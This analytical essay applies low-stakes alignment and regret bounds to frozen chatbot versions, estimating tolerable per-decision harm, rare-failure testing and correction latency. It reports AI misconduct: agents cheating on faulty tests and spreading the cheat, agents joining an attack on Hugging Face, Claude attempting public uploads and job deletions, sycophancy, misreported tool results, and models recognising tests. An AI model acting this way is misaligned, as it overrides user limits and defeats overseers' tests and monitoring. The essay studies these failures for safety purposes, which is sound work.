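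What people ask a chatbot changes over time, but most of it changes little from month to month. So the real loss should fall between 5 in 10 million (the limit for a learner that updates after every decision) and 22%.

In a simple model, the average loss per decision depends on the share of decisions that each change in the world affects. Suppose one such change happens during each version's life, on average halfway through, such as a new tax rule or a lower recommended dose for a drug. From then on, the model's answers are as bad as possible on a fraction f of its decisions, and the next version gets them all right. The total loss from each change is then ρfN/2, so the average loss per decision is ρf/2. That is 0.5% of ρ if each change affects one decision in a hundred, and 0.05% if it affects one in a thousand.

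A 22% loss over 20 versions is the same as four or five versions failing on every decision from release to replacement. No major chatbot has failed like this. The bound is so pessimistic because it covers every possibility, including this one.

The loss also depends on how quickly new versions repair the damage from a change. Suppose each new version repairs only half of the remaining damage. A change then causes half a version's worth of bad answers at first, half a version's worth in the next version, a quarter in the one after, and so on. The total is 1.5 versions' worth, compared with half a version's worth under a full repair, so the loss triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. If each version repairs 90%, the loss is only about a fifth larger than with a full repair.

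Langford and colleagues describe the middle ground more formally, using a number α, at most 1, that measures how strongly the corrections from different inputs push the model in the same direction. The regret for delayed learning falls from order √(kT) to order √(αkT). In a frozen version, a low α would mean that a missed correction seldom leads to the same mistake on the next input. To bring 22% down to 1%, α would have to be about 0.002. That figure is only a rough guide, because they derive α for inputs drawn independently, and the theorem again requires T to be at least k².

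They also warn that real inputs are often not independent. Emails and search terms, for example, vary with holidays, political events and the time of day. One remedy they suggest is shuffling the data so that similar examples do not arrive together. That works for training, but a developer cannot shuffle the order in which users arrive. On the day after an election, millions of people may ask about the result, and the same frozen version has to answer all of them.

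### Convexity

Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity the theory can fail outright. Chen and colleagues point out that if a learner must choose from separate options, and an opponent sees each choice before setting the losses, the opponent can make the regret grow in proportion to T. It assigns a loss of 1 when the learner repeats its last choice and 0 when it changes, so a learner with a limited number of changes gets no useful guarantee. Convexity prevents this by letting the learner settle on a point between the options, so that no single loss applies to it in full.

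Averaging the weights of two language models does not generally produce a model that behaves like a mixture of the two. A developer could get a true mixture by sending some users to one model and the rest to the other. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the two models' losses, so it is convex in the shares of users sent to each. But this covers only the choice among models the developer has already trained, not how good those models are.

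Christiano's reply that poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike is about the model we compare against. He also wrote in the low-stakes post that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if new evidence showed online bounds to be a problem.

Composer's history gives some support to his view. Composer, Cursor's agent, is a neural network, and regular retraining led it to exploit a loophole in its reward. A model that responds this readily to a bad reward would presumably respond to a good one as well. But Cursor's account includes no measure of regret, and Composer does only one kind of work.

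For frozen versions, the argument about convexity matters less than it first appears. Even if Christiano is right that a neural network can match the convex guarantee for online learning, that guarantee for 20 versions is still only ρ/√20 per decision. A more flexible model has the same lower limit, because the opponent's game with arrows is a very simple learning problem that a large network would also face. To do better, the developer needs more updates or more predictable inputs.

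### The model we compare against

Regret compares the learner with one fixed alternative, so a small regret guarantees a small loss only if that alternative does well. Suppose the right answer to some question alternates between 0 and 1 from one version to the next, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. A developer who trains each version only on the last one's data gets every answer wrong and suffers the greatest possible loss. The best fixed answer is off by half a point on average, so the developer's regret is only half of the actual loss.

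A more cautious developer would train on data from every past version and move only partway towards each new result. The answers would stay near 0.5, and the regret would be small. The bound ρN√M applies to a developer who learns this way, and one who always fits the latest data can do worse.

The bound is weaker when the comparison is with a model that changes along with the world. Suppose the best model changes four times, dividing the 20 versions into five stretches of four, and the developer starts afresh at each change. The regret bound for each stretch is ρN√4, or 2ρN, so the total is 10ρN, half of the greatest possible loss. If the best model changes with every version, the bound equals the greatest possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

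The problem is less serious because a model's answers can change while its weights stay fixed. A model that reads the current dosing guidance before answering a question about a drug will change its answer when the guidance changes. The fair comparison for such a model therefore stays the same for much longer. Web search and similar tools reduce the number of changes that have to wait for a new version, although they don't help when the model's own judgement is at fault.

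Christiano is not worried about the comparison. He thinks similar methods can compare the model in use with an improved version of itself. He thinks a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would also be acceptable, though he expects it to be somewhat harder. Chatbots have improved a great deal in three and a half years, so under the second comparison the first few versions would have a large regret because they were less capable, even if they were perfectly well-intentioned.

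### Feedback on every decision

The results for convex losses also assume that the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, meaning how bad its output was and how bad every other output would have been. A developer with a good scoring method comes close to this, because it can score any alternative reply to a saved conversation. A user's thumbs-down shows only that the one reply was bad.

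That second kind of feedback makes the problem much harder. Chen and colleagues cite a result for learners who see only the loss of the option they chose. With n options and fewer than K changes, the regret is of order T√n/√K, up to logarithmic factors, and never more than T. With 20 versions, this is half of the greatest possible loss if there are five options, and all of it if there are 20, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

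Scoring only some decisions is a much smaller problem. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano notes that a learner always needs some feedback, since it can't label data correctly before seeing any labels, but it doesn't need much. He gives the example of a classifier that sees billions of images and is told the right answer for a few thousand.

In a discussion with other alignment researchers, Christiano also considered a developer who scores a random share x of decisions. Regret on the scored decisions is of order ρ√(xT). Because they are a representative sample, dividing by x gives the total regret, which is of order ρ√(T/x). If the developer scores one decision in a million and updates after each score, the bound is 2×10^9 ρ, or 0.05% of the greatest possible loss.

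A frozen version also copes well with sparse scoring. One decision in a million is still 200,000 scored decisions per version. If each score can be off by at most ρ, the average over 200,000 of them is accurate to about 0.1% of ρ, which is negligible beside 22%. At this volume, then, scoring more conversations does little to improve the bound, while releasing more often improves it a lot. (An accurate average can still miss a failure that occurs once in ten million replies.)

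Other research studies learners that ask for help instead of waiting for their mistakes to be scored. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most methods with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is acceptable if every error does little harm but dangerous if some errors are permanent. Their learner can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents a method whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero over time, provided that the mentor's behaviour is learnable in the ordinary online setting.

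Asking for help would help a frozen version because an answer can prevent a bad decision without retraining. But the rate of questions falls only because the learner remembers the answers. Unless the software around it stores them, a frozen model would keep asking the same questions. If ChatGPT asked about one message in a thousand, its mentors would have to answer 4.4 million questions a day until the next version arrived.

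## How small the harm from each decision must be

The condition that ρk be small puts a limit on ρ. A frozen version makes N decisions before its developer can correct it, so the most it can lose in that time is ρN. If people would accept a loss of up to L from one version, then

ρ ≤ L / N.

With L = $10 billion and N estimated at 2×10^11, ρ can be at most five cents. The table gives the limit for other tolerances, and for the low and high estimates of N.

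| Tolerable loss from one version | Limit if N = 4.2×10^10 | Limit if N = 2×10^11 | Limit if N = 6.3×10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.4 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.16 cents |
| $10 billion | 24 cents | 5 cents | 1.6 cents |
| $100 billion | $2.40 | 50 cents | 16 cents |
| $1 trillion | $24 | $5 | $1.60 |
| $100 trillion | $2,400 | $500 | $160 |

The $100 trillion in the last row is most of what the world economy produces in a year. Even someone willing to risk that much could allow only $500 of harm per decision, and many emails, purchases and software changes can cost more than that when they go wrong.

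Ten billion dollars is about $8 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 170 replies at five cents each. Whether that is a lot depends on what the replies are worth. Christiano compares ρk with the total value at stake, which grows as people use the model more. If an aligned reply is worth ten cents on average to its reader, the regret bound over 20 versions, ρN√20, stays below the total value of the replies as long as ρ is under 45 cents, whatever N is. But if the tolerance is a fixed dollar amount, a tenfold rise in traffic cuts the limit on ρ to a tenth. A fixed tolerance makes more sense for losses so large that society could not easily recover from them.

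### One harmful action is enough

These limits apply to the worst output a model could give at any step, which can be far more harmful than the average one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calculates an average for a hypothetical chatbot. If the chatbot gives incorrect medical advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. An insurer would use the $5,000, but ρ would be at least $500,000, ten million times the five-cent limit, even if all the other replies were perfect.

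Agents can do a lot of damage with one command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automated check stopped at the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

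Suppose 300 GPUs had been running for three days, at $3 an hour each. The lost work would have been worth about $65,000. Training jobs usually save their progress, so an aligned system could have restarted them, and perhaps only an hour's work, worth $900, would have been lost for good. That is still 18,000 times the limit.

A less strict method gives each decision its own cap on losses and adds up the caps. One $900 action hardly matters if the other 200 billion decisions can cause almost no loss. This is a fair way to calculate the greatest possible loss. But the learning argument still fails for a rare, very large loss, because it happens all at once, before retraining can reduce it. Developers have to prevent such a loss in some other way or accept it.

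### Actions that nobody can undo

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Claude read each of the 998,481 sampled tool calls with its instructions and the conversation so far, and scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Claude judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain steps. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

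Anthropic grouped similar calls and published each group's average score. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory 4.8. The highest published average was 6.0, for calls that planted hidden code to steal passwords for other software. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. These averages are of limited use for estimating ρ, because a group with a low average can still contain a very dangerous call.

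The researchers list several other limitations:

- Claude did the scoring, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.
- When they checked Claude's method, it was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none. The true figure is therefore probably below 73%.
- They could not see what customers did after a call, so a person may have reviewed some actions that seemed unsupervised.
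- They could not tell real actions from simulated ones.
- The sample covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks, where one might want it most. It was 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, and 87% for the simplest ones.

At a billion actions a day, slightly more than the earlier estimate for OpenAI's agents, 0.8% is 8 million irreversible actions a day (about 93 a second), or about 500 million over 63 days. If these were the only source of harm, a $10 billion tolerance would allow an average loss of about $20 on each.

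The irreversible share is only a rough guide to stakes. Most emails to customers are harmless, though nobody can unsend them. A reversible action can still do lasting harm before it is undone, as when an agent makes a confidential file public for an hour and strangers copy it. Developers can also change what is reversible. If the software holds each outgoing email for ten minutes, an aligned system at the next step can cancel a bad one, which lowers the stakes of sending it.

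Anthropic seems to have published no newer figure for the irreversible share. In August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic suspects that many people approve without reading. If so, having a human in the loop provides less protection than the 73% suggests.

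Agents' tools are also changing. In *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use. Some only read or analyse information, while others change something in the world, for example by editing files or sending emails. Stein estimated from downloads that the second kind rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, but could not see whether anyone ran the tools they downloaded. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work like editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. If the trend has continued, 0.8% may now be too low.

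### When all copies share a fault

The five-cent limit assumes a loss of ρN, which happens only if all 200 billion decisions are as bad as possible, and no model behaves like that. If a model does the worst possible thing once in 10,000 decisions and otherwise does no harm, the expected loss is ρN/10,000, and a $10 billion tolerance allows a ρ of $500.

If the errors are independent, the total is also very predictable. The model makes about 20 million bad decisions, give or take 4,500. Multiplying N by the worst case is then needlessly strict, because the developer can estimate the total closely from the average.

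But the same weights produce all of a version's decisions, so its errors may not be independent. Suppose instead that one version in 10,000 has a fault that makes every decision as bad as possible, and that the other versions are perfect. The average error rate is still one in 10,000. A developer who released 20 versions would probably never see the fault, but if it did appear, the loss would be the full ρN.

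Real versions fall between these two cases. Statisticians measure how closely errors go together by a correlation r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all decisions succeed or fail together. If each decision goes wrong with probability p, and every pair of decisions has correlation r, the number of errors typically differs from its expected value by about

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)).

With p = 1/10,000 and r = 0, the standard deviation of the number of errors is the 4,500 above. With r at one in a million, it is 2 million, or 10% of the expected number of errors. With r at one in a thousand, it is 63 million, three times the expected number, so most versions make few errors and an occasional one makes a great many. At that correlation, the error rate over 200 billion decisions varies as much as it would over 1,000 independent ones.

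A fault in the weights usually affects only some inputs. If a model has learned the wrong dose for one drug, only people who ask about that drug are at risk. If no fault can affect more than a fraction f of decisions, the limit on ρ becomes L/(fN). This is $50 when f is one in a thousand and L is $10 billion. But nobody knows f before the fault appears.

Stein argues that because many agents run on the same few models, an alignment failure in one model spreads to every agent that relies on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term *monoculture collapse* for a similar danger, that agents running on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses. Stein also says that structural risks from large numbers of agents, including risks from agents acting alike, are still mostly theoretical.

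### How cheating spread between agents

The best experimental evidence on how agents' failures are linked comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents (16,129) ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model whose replies supplied the middle estimate of N.

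Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, usually by writing code that checked for that test's input and returned the wrong answer.

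In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. All the results below come from GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Team record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record showed a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
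| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12%.

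Even without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when their teams started with an empty record. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it.

This matters for the limit on ρ because the weights never changed. A developer who tested agents one at a time would find that 7% cheated. If the agents then worked in teams with an accepted cheat on record, the actual rate could be 13 times as high, and the errors would come in clusters.

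Other results show that shared weights don't make failure inevitable. All 84 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test and followed the rule. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so we don't know how often cheating would start by itself in ordinary work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes false proofs spreading through a shared library of accepted work, but 86 of the 100 agents did not cheat.

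A serious case has also occurred outside an experiment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during internal testing, and about 700 of them gradually joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack a week later. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents would probably not have found the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That would make them more likely to join in than an average agent.

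Most chatbot conversations are separate, so a bad reply in one usually can't influence another. Bad replies are correlated mainly because of faults in the weights or software that all users share. Agents have this problem too, and one agent's mistake can also lead to others because agents read each other's code, notes and messages.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

Multiplying ρ by N treats harm as additive across decisions, but some harms come from a combination of steps. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents took about 17,600 actions. Most of the actions failed, but together they opened a way in.

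The low-stakes condition does not cover the earlier example of a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, because the whole loss falls on the last step. That makes it a problem for high-stakes alignment, which aims to ensure that no single action causes a disaster. But *low vs high stakes alignment* excludes bad outcomes that result from many small steps from its definition of high-stakes alignment, so researchers working on it would have to recognise the hundredth step as the disastrous one, which is hard if it looks like the other 99.

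The answer is different if someone else takes the last step. Suppose an agent leaves a password in a public file and a thief finds it a month later. An aligned system can't prevent the theft by refusing to act, because the thief takes that step. The stakes of leaving the password there are the expected harm from the theft, minus whatever harm an aligned system could prevent by noticing the file and removing it. If those stakes are small each time, the condition can still hold.

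The low-stakes condition covers a world that slowly deteriorates. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No single decision matters much there, and developers have time to retrain the AI repeatedly. Things can still go badly wrong, because people who don't understand a harmful change may score it as a good one.

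Suppose an imperfect objective makes each decision do five cents of harm that nobody recognises. Each version then causes the full $10 billion of harm, which adds up to $480 billion over 3,000 days, or about 48 versions. The five-cent limit keeps the harm from each version within the tolerance, but it can't stop the harm from continuing.

A few early decisions in a slow decline may also matter much more than the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the dangers of incremental AI development, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that near-term choices may determine whether a society takes a path that inevitably ends in disaster. If so, those choices have very high stakes, and the world only seems to meet the low-stakes condition.

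In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust between people. Eventually, society is so fragile that a modest shock causes a sudden, irreversible collapse as failures spread from one system to another. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes a catastrophe abruptly.

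If an outside shock, such as a natural disaster, triggers a collapse, each earlier decision matters because it made the collapse slightly more likely. For a collapse that would cost $100 trillion, a decision stays within the five-cent limit only if it raises the chance of collapse by no more than one in 2 quadrillion. Nobody could measure an effect that small in a single reply, but if all 200 billion replies from one version had it, together they would raise the chance of collapse by one in 10,000.

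If an AI decision provides the final shock, its stakes are enormous and the condition fails. This can happen even after the condition has held for years, because ρ depends on the state of the world as well as on the model. A false rumour in a chatbot's reply might do almost no harm while people trust their banks, but might start a bank run once they don't.

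## Rare failures and the time taken to correct them

Some of the most harmful outputs may also be among the rarest. Developers test a model before release, but a version that makes 200 billion decisions could still fail many times, even if it passed a very large number of tests without a failure.

If a model fails with probability p on each input, and a developer tests it on n inputs like those users will send, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

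| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 2×10^11 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 600 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 6 million |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 60,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 600 |
| 600 billion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one failure per version, the developer would need to run three tests for every decision the version will ever make. The true rate may be far below the limit. But the rule also assumes that test inputs resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same on both, which is doubtful. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests and only about 5% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass all 100,000 tests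 and still fail often in use.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get more information from a small test set. Each reply is either bad or not, so a test with no bad replies yields very little information. But even a question that the model nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They measure it by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by using the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

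Jones and colleagues then look only at the riskiest questions and at how the risk grows as the set gets larger. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have a probability of 1%, the riskiest in 100,000 will have 10%, and the riskiest in a million about 32%. Researchers can make this forecast without seeing a harmful answer. In practice, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns the pattern into a straight line, then fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

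The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 questions were used to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

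They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single question is likely to produce one. If each of 200 billion decisions had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, there would be about 200 failures, though no particular question would look suspicious.

The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test questions to 2×10^11 decisions is a jump of more than eight orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot. That may be optimistic, because in one of their experiments the forecasts were slightly too high and the error grew with the length of the forecast. A developer who wanted to stay within three orders of magnitude would need 200 million test questions,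 about as many messages as ChatGPT now receives in 65 minutes. A large company could run that many. But the study also assumes that the questions come from the same source before and after release, and people who try to misuse a chatbot change their questions when the old ones stop working.

Later work has concentrated on estimating small probabilities from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for any single input. The researchers alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collect its replies, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary attempts would usually produce no harmful reply. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach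 rare events in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Some estimates needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they studied only overlong and repetitive replies, and a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

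### Failure rates in real traffic

OpenAI published misbehaviour rates from real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write it instead. AI graders then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur. After release, the researchers tested the forecast by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

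The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The last column applies the measured rate to 2×10^11 decisions.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | Cases in 2×10^11 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise | 127 | 322 | 640 million |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 198 | 207 | 410 million |
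| Disallowed sexual content | 92 | 110 | 220 million |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while claiming to have searched | 1.7 | 35 | 70 million |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 10 million |
| Praise or help for extremist causes | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9 million |
| Unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 7 million |

The last column is only an illustration, because the study covered the slower Thinking models and most people use a faster default model. The graders also make mistakes, and most of these cases probably do little harm. Still, a rate of 3.7 in 100,000 would be hard to detect in an ordinary test set, and over one version it would amount to millions of conversations about self-harm.

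The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption mainly where a rate changed by at least half, doing so in 8 of 11 such categories. The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

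They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none in GPT-5.4's conversations. With 700,000 conversations, they could expect to catch any new kind that occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. They could have missed anything rarer, which could still occur up to 5.7 million times in one version. The lowest rate OpenAI says it can measure is about one in 200,000 messages, or a million cases per version. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones, but would happen about 20,000 times before the version was replaced.

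A failure rate can also change after release, even though the weights stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week within one model's life than they differed between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from new system prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in what people ask.

### Accepting a known error rate

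If testing can't exclude failures, a developer can try to show that a certain rate of failure is tolerable and that training will keep the rate from rising. Buhl and colleagues take this approach in their safety case for an AI research agent. They would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. They hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy even on questions that people could not judge unaided.

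The same training would continue while the agent worked. Every answer and every action would go to a debate, and the developer would update the model every k steps. The argument then needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate well.
2. A system that debates well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
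4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

To defend the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions, Z, a system would need to sabotage the research. They treat each error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company wipes the data centre, and ε is one in 1,000, the expected number of bad actions is ten. If Z is 30 and errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more bad actions is about one in four million. Without the wipe, errors from successive runs could add up. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate anyway.

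With the same ε, a frozen chatbot would make 200 million bad decisions before its replacement, so Z would have to be larger than that. The third claim would also fail, because the version isn't trained during its life. The third and fourth claims also fail in high-stakes use. Even for the sealed research agent, Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques make the argument strong. One large gap is that nobody knows how to make sure a system in training isn't avoiding certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

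### Stopping a fault before the next version

A fault can be stopped before the version that has it is replaced. The number of bad decisions it causes is its rate, times the number of decisions per day, times the days until somebody notices and stops it. Developers have at least three ways to stop a fault without training a new model. They can go back to the previous version, change the system prompt, or add a filter that blocks certain requests or replies.

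Each of these fixes works only for some faults. Reverting to an older version removes a fault that the latest update introduced, but it restores whatever was wrong with the older version. A system prompt can discourage a general habit, such as flattery, more easily than it can correct thousands of separate false beliefs. A filter needs a pattern to look for, but it can act before any harm occurs. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar approach for high-stakes use, in which the system proposes many candidate actions and a judging process screens them before the system carries one out.

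The best-documented fast correction followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

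OpenAI has not said how many messages the faulty version answered, but we can estimate the number. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At 26 messages each per week, they sent about 1.9 billion a day. TechSpot's counts for June 2024 and June 2025 give almost the same figure for late April if traffic grew at a steady rate in between.

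| Dates in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Assumed exposure | Messages answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update | Half of users on average | 1.9 billion |
| 26–27 April | Monitored it, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday | All users | 3.7 billion |
| 28–29 April | Restored the previous version | Equivalent to one full day | 1.9 billion |
| Total | | | 7.4 billion |

The true number is probably somewhat lower, since GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default but not its only model, and many of the replies must have been harmless. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, about one every ten weeks. If this update had stayed in use that long, it would have answered about 130 billion messages, roughly 18 times as many. At today's volume, the equivalent of four full days would be 18 billion messages, or 9% of the working estimate of N. So for a fault like this one,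 the latency is much shorter than the life of a version.

But OpenAI missed this fault before release, even though it was easy to notice. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It believes the cause was partly a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because they were part of the problem.

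OpenAI has stopped some faults at a much smaller scale since then. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that only some employees could use. It failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. Few people had used the model, so it had made relatively few decisions before the pause. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. Those failures were evidently common enough to show up before the planned release.

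Problems with agents can also stay hidden for longer than a chatbot's flattery of all its users. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### How many decisions anyone judges

Christiano defines latency on the assumption that developers can train on all the data up to a given step. For a chatbot, that would mean judging every reply. If a person needed one minute per reply, judging ChatGPT's 4.4 billion messages a day would take about 9 million full-time workers. AI graders are far cheaper, but Williams and colleagues gave their graders a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. With 20 kinds, grading every reply that way would take 88 billion requests a day.

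The companies do not seem to publish the share of replies they judge, or the share they use in training. The GPT-5.4 study gives a rough idea. Its 700,000 conversations came from two weeks in March 2026, when ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users. At the usual rate, those users would have sent about 47 billion messages in that time. Williams and colleagues judged one reply per conversation, or about one for every 67,000 messages. The share was higher for the Thinking models they studied, and OpenAI may well judge other replies for other purposes.

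A rare fault can go unnoticed for years in a sample of this size. Suppose a developer grades one in 67,000 replies at random and needs ten bad examples to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assume their own search would need the same number. The table shows how long it takes to find ten at 4.4 billion replies a day.

| How often the fault occurs | Time until the developer has ten examples | New versions in that time, at one every 63 days |
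|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 replies | 4 hours | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 days | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 5 months | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 years | 24 |

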